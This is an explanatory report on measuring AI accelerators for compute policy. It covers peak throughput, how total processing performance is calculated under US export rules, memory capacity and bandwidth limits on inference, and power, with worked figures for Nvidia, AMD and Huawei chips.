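# Measuring AI chips for compute policy: peak throughput, memory and energy

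## What the three figures describe and who uses them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The most widely used are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Governments, analysts and electricity planners describe these chips mainly by three kinds of figure. Peak throughput is the number of arithmetic operations a chip could do per second if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Memory figures cover how much data the chip can hold in nearby memory and how fast it can access that data. Power is the rate at which the chip draws electricity. Manufacturers list all of these on a chip's data sheet.

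### What the chip does

An AI model consists largely of numbers, often billions of them, arranged in large tables called matrices. To answer a question, the chip multiplies a table of input values by one table of the model's numbers after another. Each cell of the result is a sum of products, which the chip computes by multiplying two numbers, adding the product to a running total, and repeating. Multiplying two four-by-four tables takes 64 of these multiply-and-add steps, since the result has 16 cells and each cell needs four. Each step counts as two operations, so this small example takes 128 operations.

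Each cell of the result can be calculated independently, so thousands of circuits can work on the table at once. GPUs have many small arithmetic units, so they suit this work far better than a laptop's general-purpose processor. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia specialised its chips further. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores, and each of the first ones could do all 64 steps of the four-by-four example in one tick of the chip's clock. Training a model uses the same arithmetic as running it, but it adds passes that adjust the model's numbers and processes enormous amounts of data.

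The work can stall because the chip has too few arithmetic units, because the numbers don't fit in memory or don't arrive from it quickly enough, or because the chip, the building or the local grid can't supply more electricity or remove more heat.

### The H100 as a yardstick

Analysts commonly compare AI chips with the Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from the 2022 Hopper generation, even though Nvidia has since released faster chips. A chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) rating is its peak 8-bit throughput divided by that of an H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would cover any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or of memory.

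| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | Figure |
|---|---|
| Peak throughput, 32-bit numbers (FP32) | 67 trillion FLOP/s |
| Peak throughput, 16-bit numbers (FP16) | 989 trillion FLOP/s |
| Peak throughput, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s |
| Maximum rated power | 700 W |

NVIDIA's product page lists FP16 and FP8 throughput twice as high as the table does, because it assumes sparse data, in which at least two of every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. The table gives the dense figures, which assume no skipping. They agree with the roughly 990 and 1,980 trillion operations per second that the research organisation Epoch AI records for 16-bit and 8-bit work. The name "H100" can also refer to another version, the H100 NVL, which has 94 GB of memory, somewhat lower throughput and a rated power of 350 to 400 W.

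### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind described above. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. The spellings are easy to confuse because Nvidia writes "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while legal commentators often write "FLOPs" for a total number of operations.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. At its peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, a single H100 would need about 320 years. Ten thousand H100s running at peak throughout would need just under 12 days. Epoch AI estimates that training jobs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak in practice, which would stretch the 12 days to between two and a half and eight and a half weeks.

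Some proposals for international AI agreements limit both the total computation used to train a model and the speed of the computing system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give numbers. Aguirre's proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and computing systems faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. A system at that speed limit would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^27 FLOP. Miotti's proposal has the same limit on the total but a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, so the same run would take more than three years. The speed limit determines how much time inspectors would have to notice someone approaching the limit on the total.

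A FLOP or FLOP/s figure means little without its number format. A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits (zeros and ones), and formats such as FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 are named after that count. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but each number takes up less memory and the circuits that handle it take up less of the chip. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles peak throughput. Going from 32 bits to 16 multiplies it by about 15, far more than the shorter format alone would explain, because the FP16 figure is for the Tensor Cores and the FP32 figure is for the ordinary cores.

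The same chip can therefore be accurately rated at 67 trillion or 1,979 trillion operations per second, depending on the number format. AI developers have been moving towards shorter formats because models tolerate the lost precision well, and Nvidia's 2024 generation of Tensor Cores added direct support for 4-bit numbers. Comparing an old chip with a new one requires figures for the same format.

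### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

Capacity is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes (GB). Bandwidth is how fast the chip can read or write that data, in gigabytes per second. Since 2016 Nvidia has equipped its data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory in the same package as the processor.

Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on a chip. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB in FP16, at two bytes each, so it cannot fit on one H100. In FP8 it needs 70 GB and fits with little room to spare. Memory bandwidth limits how quickly the arithmetic units receive data. The H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. In FP16 it can fetch about 1.7 trillion numbers per second and perform 989 trillion operations per second, so it reaches its peak only if it uses each number it fetches in about 590 operations. Some AI work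 reuses numbers that heavily. In other work, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time, and a higher peak throughput would not help.

This problem has become more common because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 throughput of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Engineers call this growing mismatch the memory wall.

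### Power and energy

A watt (W) measures power, the rate at which a device uses electricity. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) measures energy, the amount of electricity used over some period. An H100 at its rated maximum of 700 W uses 0.7 kWh every hour, or about 6,100 kWh if it runs that way for a year. The 10,000 chips in the training example would together draw 7 megawatts (MW), or 7 million watts, at peak. Over 12 days at that rate they would use about 2 million kWh, not counting cooling or other equipment.

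Power matters to grid operators because they must supply enough electricity at every moment, whatever the monthly total. It matters to data centre engineers for the same reason, and because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) describes how the planned power draw of each server and rack determines the cooling and electrical equipment a building needs. According to the paper, memory systems alone can take 25% to 40% of a data centre's power, so the choice to fit more or faster memory also affects how much electricity the data centre needs.

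### From chip to data centre

Developers train large models on many chips at once. Google, for example, used 6,144 chips to train its PaLM model, published in 2022. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 chips, which together have 640 GB of memory and can draw 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server. The chips share out the model among themselves and constantly exchange intermediate results, so training depends on how fast each chip can exchange data with the others, which is called its interconnect bandwidth. Within a server, the H100s use NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, at up to 900 GB/s each, about seven times what the standard connection inside a computer (PCIe) allows. Many servers together form what Nvidia calls a SuperPOD, and slower network links, Ethernet or InfiniBand, connect one SuperPOD to the next.

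A cluster is a group of chips that works as one machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. Regulators need a more exact definition. The proposed treaty counts chips as networked if they share a site, if they work on a job together, or if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second (about 3 GB/s). That is a tiny fraction of what NVLink carries, so the definition would include quite loosely connected groups.

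A data centre is the building, or set of buildings, that houses computing equipment with its power supply and cooling. It can contain the clusters of several customers. A cluster can also span several data centres, so a rule that counts chips building by building would miss some large systems.

### The decisions that rest on the figures

Four kinds of policy decision use these figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, decides which chips may go abroad partly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is peak throughput, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the number format. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers sales to China and Macau case by case only for chips below set limits on TPP and memory bandwidth.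 For rented computing power, BIS has since November 2026 required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Legislators use the total computation in a training run to decide which AI models are subject to legal duties, and California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Utilities and data-centre developers start from the power of the chips when they plan how much electricity a site will need. Large AI clusters can run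 at tens or hundreds of megawatts, according to He.

Analysts outside government work from the same data sheets. Epoch AI maintains a public dataset of more than 180 AI accelerators. It takes each chip's specifications from the manufacturer's documents and its launch price from news reports and price archives.

### Why officials regulate through hardware

Policymakers mostly care about what an AI model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, but they can test for that only once the model exists. A chip's data sheet is available before the chip is sold, and the January 2026 rule takes advantage of this. An exporter who wants case-by-case review must state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, interconnect bandwidth and peak power consumption. An independent American laboratory must confirm these specifications before the shipment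 leaves the United States, and it may do so by testing a sample it chooses.

The EU's AI Act uses a number derived from hardware as a proxy for capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act is concerned with general-purpose models that have "high impact capabilities", and regulators presume that a model has them when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on evidence that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of models in this class must notify the Commission while the model is still in development. Planned computation can trigger that duty before there is a finished model to test.

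BIS reasons in a similar way in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented computing. It justifies its limit by what computing power on that scale makes possible, namely training and running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. (The rule's text has "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write AI, because of an executive order on terminology.)

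Sastry and colleagues give the fullest general case for governing AI through hardware. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost and without depriving anyone else of them, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Large-scale AI work is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Very few companies can design the most advanced chips, manufacture them or build the lithography machines that print their circuits, so a government has few firms to deal with. Sastry and colleagues also argue that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify.

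Peak throughput is easier to measure than the throughput a cluster achieves on a real job. The high end of Epoch AI's range is at least three times the low end, so an official who has to infer a training run's size from the number of chips and days could put it on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Sastry and colleagues themselves list other weaknesses. Better algorithms and chips make any fixed threshold less effective over time. Monitoring can expose private or commercially sensitive information, and controls can concentrate power in whoever runs them. Buyers have reason to smuggle chips or develop their own supply chain. Some dangerous models, such as specialised military ones, may need very little computing power. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from regulation to protect ordinary users, and accept that governments will probably need other kinds of rules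 for small models that do serious harm.

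## Calculating a chip's peak throughput from its data sheet

A chip has a different peak throughput in each number format, and manufacturers tend to advertise the highest ones. For export rules, BIS needs a single score that an exporter and an official will both arrive at. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can calculate from a data sheet in four steps:

1. Find the chip's peak rate in each number format, in trillions of operations per second.
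2. Where a rate assumes sparse data, use the dense rate instead.
3. Multiply each dense rate by the number of bits in its format.
4. Keep the highest result.

NVIDIA (2024) lists 3,958 trillion FP8 operations per second for the SXM version of the H100, with a footnote identifying this as a sparse rate. The dense rate is half that, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by the format's 8 bits gives 15,832. The table shows the same calculation for the chip's other formats.

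| H100 SXM format | Listed rate (trillions/s) | Dense rate | Bits | Dense rate × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (Tensor Cores) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| FP32 (ordinary cores) | 67 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| TF32 (Tensor Cores) | 989, sparse | 494.5 | 32 | 15,824 |
| FP16 (Tensor Cores) | 1,979, sparse | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP8 (Tensor Cores) | 3,958, sparse | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

TF32 is an Nvidia format that takes up 32 bits but has about the precision of FP16. FP8 and FP16 tie for the highest result, so the H100's TPP is 15,832, which analysts usually round to 15,800.

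### The legal definition

BIS files controlled goods under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), and advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote that entry a year after creating it, partly to simplify the calculations. The definition of TPP is in the technical notes to the entry, which BIS reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

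TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, is the multiply-and-add step of matrix multiplication. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because chip makers conventionally count each step as two operations on their data sheets. So 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the dense rate on the data sheet, which doesn't need to be doubled again. The H100 does about 990 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in FP8, which Nvidia counts as 1,979 trillion operations. Entering 1,979 as the MacTOPS would give about 31,700, twice the correct score.

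Under BIS's rules, the bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so multiplying 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers counts as 8 bits. The length of the running total makes no difference. If a chip can process both sparse and dense data, only the dense rate counts. Different number formats can give the same score. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The same formula applies to GPUs, tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's AI chips), programmable chips and other processors.

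MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its product literature. Data sheets also matter when a factory makes or packages an advanced logic chip for another company. The factory must presume that the strictest part of ECCN 3A090 covers the chip, and one way to overcome that presumption is to obtain a data sheet, or another statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised.

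The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same definition of TPP in its January 2026 rule on sales to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau's November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a factory can overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. The summary lists no change to the TPP formula.

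### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it, and a finished package may contain several dies. The applicable area is the total area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. In a non-planar transistor, the part that carries current stands up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. Manufacturers adopted this design for their most advanced processors around the 16-nanometre generation.

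The area excludes the memory stacks beside the processor and any logic dies made with older, flat transistors. If a die qualifies, all of it counts, including the parts that only store data or communicate with other chips.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of 19.4, which implies an area of about 814 square millimetres. If Nvidia sold the same die with half its arithmetic units switched off, both TPP and density would halve. If it put two full dies in one package, TPP and area would both double, and density would stay at 19.4. Dividing the TPP of that two-die package by the area of one die would give 38.8, twice the correct density.

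BIS's export limits combine TPP and density. Dean's forecast also uses both, counting a chip as relevant to AI only if it has a TPP of at least 4,000 and a density of at least 4. Dean considers TPP most directly relevant to training, but the forecast uses memory bandwidth to estimate how fast chips could run AI research assistants.

### The scores of six chips

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same peak arithmetic rate, so their TPP is the same. Press reports on the November 2026 rule are consistent with this. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 chips of either kind, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. Nvidia made the H20, a much slower chip in the same family, for the Chinese market when US rules barred its faster chips. Analysts usually put its rate at 296 trillion FP8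 operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 2,370.

The Bureau of Industry and Security names AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, so its dense FP8 rate must be under 2,625 trillion operations per second. The commonly quoted rate is about 2,610 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, within 1% of the limit.

The GB200 comes from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a Blackwell GPU reaches up to 10 petaflops, or 10,000 trillion operations per second, in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4. Multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 40,000. Dean's FP16 rate for the closely related B200 is 2,500 trillion operations per second, which also gives 40,000 when multiplied by 16. VOA estimates that 12 million TPP is roughly 330 advanced chips, or about 36,000 TPP per chip, which would fit a slower version of Blackwell.

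For Huawei's Ascend 910C, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, use 780 to 800 trillion FP16 operations per second.

| Chip | Dense rate (trillions/s) | Format | TPP | Source for the rate or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | FP8 | about 2,370 | Analysts' usual figure |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780–800 | FP16 | 12,480–12,800 | You and colleagues |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 1,979 | FP8 | 15,832 | NVIDIA |
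| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | FP8 | 15,832 | Same rate as the H100; The Vanguard USA implies about 16,000 |
| AMD MI325X | about 2,610 | FP8 | about 20,900 | Usual figure; Bureau of Industry and Security has it below 21,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 10,000 | FP4 | 40,000 | SiliconANGLE |

### Several published figures for one chip

Huawei's chips are harder to score than Nvidia's because their published specifications differ. People commonly quote the Ascend 910B at 320 trillion FP16 operations per second, but You and colleagues at Epoch AI, who compile chip sales data, found figures from 280 to 400 trillion for different variants. So its TPP could be anywhere from 4,480 to 6,400. The strictest US controls cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever their density. The low figure is below that threshold and the high one is a third above it. Huawei doesn't need American permission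 to sell its own chip in China, but the score matters to US policymakers judging whether an American chip would be better than what Chinese buyers can already get.

The disagreement over the 910C is much smaller. Most sources give 800 trillion, which may be rounded, and the research firm SemiAnalysis gives 780 trillion. Huawei has published no 8-bit rate for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is about double the FP16 rate, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. This assumption barely affects TPP, because doubling the rate while halving the bits gives the same score. It matters more for H100-equivalents, which are calculated directly from the 8-bit rate.

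You et al. run a simulation that draws a value from each chip's range many times, and they report the spread of the results instead of choosing one figure per chip. This works well for estimating a country's total computing power, but someone who needs the TPP of one chip still has to find out which variant it is.

### What multiplying by bit length does

On most chips, halving the bit length of the numbers roughly doubles the rate, since the same wiring can deliver twice as many of the shorter numbers to the arithmetic units. The rate times the bit length therefore stays about the same, which is why the H100 scores 15,832 in both FP8 and FP16. This lets an official compare a chip whose maker publishes only FP16 rates with one whose maker publishes FP8 rates. Multiplying by bit length also makes the score harder to inflate. If BIS counted only operations, a designer could greatly raise a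 chip's score by adding support for 2-bit numbers, even if nobody could use them.

However, TPP leaves out any gain that comes only from lower precision. A GB200 GPU does 10,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit floating point (FP4), the shortest floating-point format it supports. That is about five times the H100's 1,979 trillion in FP8, the shortest the H100 supports, but the GB200 GPU's TPP is only about 2.5 times as high. The fivefold figure is the better guide to the gain for a company whose model works as well in FP4 as in FP8, while the 2.5-fold figure is better for a company that trains in FP16.

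Under TPP, one 16-bit operation counts as four 4-bit operations. Whether that is fair depends on how much precision a job needs. As more work moves to FP4, a chip that supports FP4 can do twice as much of that work per second as a chip with the same TPP whose lowest precision is FP8.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to use a sparse rate. The number 1,979 is especially easy to misuse because it is both the H100's sparse FP16 rate, which Nvidia lists, and its dense FP8 rate, which the reader has to calculate. Multiplying the sparse FP16 rate by 16 gives 31,664, double the correct TPP. FP8 and FP16 should give about the same score when both rates are dense. If one score is twice the other, someone has probably halved only one of the rates.

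Comparing rates in different formats causes errors of a similar size. The Ascend 910C's 800 trillion operations per second looks like 40% of the H100's 1,979 trillion, but the 910C's rate is for FP16 and the H100's is for FP8. The H100's FP16 rate is 989 trillion, so the 910C's peak is about 81% of the H100's, which is also the ratio of their TPP scores.

It's also important to check whether a figure describes one card or several. NVIDIA lists the H100 NVL at 7,916 trillion sparse FP8 operations per second in one version of its data sheet and 3,341 trillion in another. The higher figure is for a pair of cards with 188 GB of memory between them, and the lower one is for a single card. Halving the higher figure gives 3,958 trillion per card, which still doesn't match the 3,341 trillion in the other version. The two per-card figures give TPPs of 15,832 and about 13,360. The H100 PCIe, a separate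 model, has a dense FP8 rate of 1,513 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 12,100.

Newer products have more levels that can be mistaken for a single chip. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs and a general-purpose processor, so counting it as one chip doubles the TPP to 80,000. Each GPU contains two large dies. In 2025 Nvidia announced that, starting with its Rubin generation, it would name its server racks after the number of dies, so a rack with 72 GPUs would be an "NVL144". At the launch in January 2026 it went back to "NVL72". WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 200 petaflops for a compute tray, one of the shelves in such a rack. A tray holds two superchips, or four GPUs, so each GPU provides 50 petaflops.

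### Rubin and the compressed headline figure

That 50 petaflops is Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, its newest generation. It is a 4-bit rate for inference, which means running a trained model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists the GPU's rates in each format:

| Rubin GPU format | Rate (trillions/s) | Bits | Rate × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, inference | 50,000 ("with sparsity") | 4 | 200,000 |
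| NVFP4, training | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |
| FP8, training | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |
| FP16 | 4,000 | 16 | 64,000 |
| TF32 | 2,000 | 32 | 64,000 |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 250 | 8 | 2,000 |

The inference figure almost certainly assumes compression. NVIDIA's Rubin platform page describes adaptive compression as a feature to boost NVFP4 inference performance, and Tom's Hardware labels the 50 petaflops "with sparsity". For a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA lists 4-bit rates of 2 zettaflops (2 × 10^21 FLOP/s) for inference and 1.4 zettaflops for training, with different footnotes. That is 50 and 35 petaflops per GPU. An NVFP4 multiplication is the same arithmetic for training and inference, so compression is the most likely reason for the gap.

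For TPP, 140,000 is therefore the better score. BIS excluded sparse rates but didn't mention compression in its technical notes, so someone could argue for 200,000 because BIS takes the manufacturer's highest claim. But if the gain from compression depends on zeros or other redundancy in the data, it's the same kind of gain that BIS told exporters to leave out. A single Rubin GPU is far above the export limits at either score. The choice does matter for rented computing power, where a customer would reach 12 million TPP with about 86 GPUs at 140,000 each, or 60 at 200,000.

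Rubin also breaks the pattern in which every format gives about the same score. Nvidia improved its low-precision arithmetic far more than its FP16 arithmetic, so the chip scores 140,000 in FP8 and only 64,000 in FP16. Its INT8 rate is lower than the H100's, so comparing the chips on INT8 alone would make Rubin look slower. Taking the highest result avoids this, but Rubin's TPP then describes its performance in FP8 or FP4, and a developer who needs FP16 gets less than half of it.

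Rubin's speedup over Blackwell depends on which rates one compares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, Rubin is five times as fast as the GB200 for inference and 3.5 times as fast for training, both in NVFP4. The fivefold figure compares Rubin's rate with compression to Blackwell's 10 petaflops, while the 3.5-fold figure excludes compression. In FP16, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast.

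The same split led to errors in an earlier forecast. In April 2025, Dean projected that Rubin would reach 6,000 trillion FP16 operations per second, which would be a TPP of 96,000 if every format gave the same score. The actual FP16 rate was a third lower than projected, but the actual TPP was nearly 50% higher than 96,000.

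## Measuring memory capacity and bandwidth

TPP does not measure memory. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, and can read it 43% faster. The difference matters most when a company runs a trained language model for customers, because that work often depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

### Whether a model fits

To run a model at full speed, a chip needs the model's weights (the parameters learned in training) in its memory. The Chinese model Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion weights, which take up 397 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each. Five H100s have 400 GB of memory in total, which leaves 3 GB for everything else. A DGX H100 server has eight H100s and 640 GB, which leaves 243 GB.

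Most of the remaining space goes to the key-value cache, or KV cache. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chip saves intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again each time the model adds a new one. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this cache in bytes, at two bytes per number:

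Cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes

The formula starts with a 2 because the chip stores both keys and values. The numbers of layers and heads depend on the model's design. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so each token adds about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 4,096 tokens needs 1.3 GB, and one of 131,072 tokens needs 42.9 GB.

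Each conversation needs its own cache. If Qwen 3.5's caches were the same size as Llama's, the 243 GB left on the eight-chip server would hold about 180 of the short conversations but only five of the long ones.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a case with less memory to spare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up at least 800 GB even at 4 bits each. A server with eight 141 GB H20s has 1,128 GB of memory, enough for only one request at a time when requests run to a million tokens. Two such servers together have room for four, because the weights still take up the same space and all the extra memory can go to caches.

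### How fast a chip can write text

A language model writes one token at a time, and to produce each token the chip has to multiply by the weights again. The weights don't fit in the small, fast storage on the processor itself, so the chip reads them from memory every time. This puts a ceiling on its speed:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing power, divides a chip's memory bandwidth by the model's size to estimate the maximum speed for one user. An H100 reads 3,350 GB/s, so with a 70 GB model (70 billion weights at 8 bits each) it can write at most about 48 tokens per second. The same formula gives 57 tokens per second for the H20, which reads 4,000 GB/s, and 69 for the H200, which reads 4,800 GB/s.

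Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations. The H100 can do these in 0.07 milliseconds at its FP8 peak, but it needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the TPP and the same memory would generate tokens no faster.

The chip also has to read the user's cache for each token. For a short conversation, this adds about 2% to the 70 GB. For a conversation of 131,072 tokens, it adds about 60%, which would cut the H200's ceiling from 69 tokens per second to about 43.

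Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Qwen 3.5 uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights per token. Eight H100s can together read 26,800 GB/s, so the ceiling for one user is about 1,580 tokens per second, compared with 68 if the model needed every weight. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* apply the same formula to a server with eight B200s, which can read 64,000 GB/s. The model GLM-5 needs about 21 GB per token in 4-bit format, so its ceiling on that server is 3,047 tokens per second.

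The total number of weights determines how much memory a model needs, while the number it uses per token determines the maximum speed at which a chip can generate text. Real systems usually run well below that speed because their chips also have to exchange data with each other.

### Serving many users at once

Operators use batching to generate the next token for many users together, so the chip reads the weights only once for all of them. If reading the caches took no time, an H100 running the 70 GB model could still generate about 48 tokens per second for each of 20 users, or 960 in total.

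A chip's total output grows as it processes more tokens at once, until the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. According to Akash Network, an H100 needs to process about 295 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, while real chat traffic usually involves about 20. By the same calculation, an H20 needs only about 37, because it has faster memory and far slower arithmetic.

Memory capacity can limit batch size, the number of conversations a chip processes at once. An H100 holding 70 GB of weights has 10 GB left, enough for the caches of seven conversations of 4,096 tokens each. With the same weights, a 96 GB H20 has room for 19. Akash Network reports that the H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100, although its memory bandwidth is only 43% higher. Larger batches probably explain much of the remaining speedup.

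Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, measured the effect of batching at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on groups of 16 H20s:

| Requests per chip at once | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 |
| 8 | 278 | 35 |
| 32 | 675 | 21 |
| 48 | 714 | 15 |

Increasing the batch size from one request to eight multiplied total tokens per second by more than six. Increasing it from 32 to 48 added only 6%, and each user waited about 40% longer for a token. A claim about tokens per second therefore needs to include the batch size or the speed each user gets.

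### When memory is the limit and when arithmetic is

The same reasoning works for any job. Patel and Singh use the roofline model, a standard rule in computer engineering:

Achievable operations per second = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (bandwidth × operations per byte read)

Memory bandwidth limits a job if the job needs more bytes per thousand operations than the chip can supply in the time it takes to do them. Otherwise, arithmetic throughput is the limit. At peak FP8 throughput, the H100 can supply about 1.7 bytes per thousand operations, the H200 about 2.4 and the H20 about 13.5. The table assumes a model with 8-bit weights that uses all of them for every token, and it ignores the caches.

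| Job | Bytes needed per 1,000 operations | What limits an H100 | What limits an H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for 1 user | 500 | Memory | Memory |
| Writing for 20 users | 25 | Memory | Memory |
| Writing for 100 users | 5 | Memory | Arithmetic |
| Reading a 1,500-token prompt | 0.33 | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |

Reading a prompt needs so few bytes because the chip has the whole text from the start. It can process all 1,500 tokens together and use each weight 1,500 times per load from memory. It can't do this when writing for a single user, because each token depends on the one before.

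Caches make writing output more dependent on memory than the table suggests. A larger batch shares each read of the weights among more users, but every user adds another cache to read. Patel and Singh conclude that, at any batch size, memory bandwidth limits the part of the model that uses the cache.

### The H20 against the H100

The H20's TPP is roughly one seventh of the H100's, but in April 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote that the H20 was 20% faster at inference. It argued that the export rules missed the chips that mattered for running models, and proposed making memory bandwidth one of the measures in those rules. A July letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, also singled out the H20's high-bandwidth memory as critical for inference.

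The institute's only source for the 20% figure is a November 2023 article, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, in which Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Nvidia had only product samples at the time and expected to begin mass production within a month, so the figure came before any large-scale use. The institute repeated it without specifying the model, batch size or prompt length.

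The ceiling formula gives almost the same number, because the H20's memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s) is 19% higher than the H100's (3,350 GB/s). This suggests that the claim describes generating text in small batches, where memory bandwidth limits speed.

For the 70 GB model, the H20 keeps its 19% lead until the batch reaches about 37 users. Its arithmetic speed then limits it while the H100 continues to gain, and the two chips are equally fast at about 44 users. With 295 users, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. These figures assume that enough chips share the work to hold the caches, but otherwise ignore them.

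Long prompts also favour the H100. At peak, it needs about 0.07 milliseconds to read each token of a prompt, against 0.47 for the H20. For a single user, the H20 finishes sooner only if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer, as when a chatbot answers a short question. A coding assistant that reads 50,000 tokens of software and writes 300 would take about 29 seconds on the H20 and 10 on the H100.

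Architects' Tech Alliance's *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, a trade article, also says the H20 has high throughput on large models despite its weaker arithmetic performance, but it relies on theoretical calculations.

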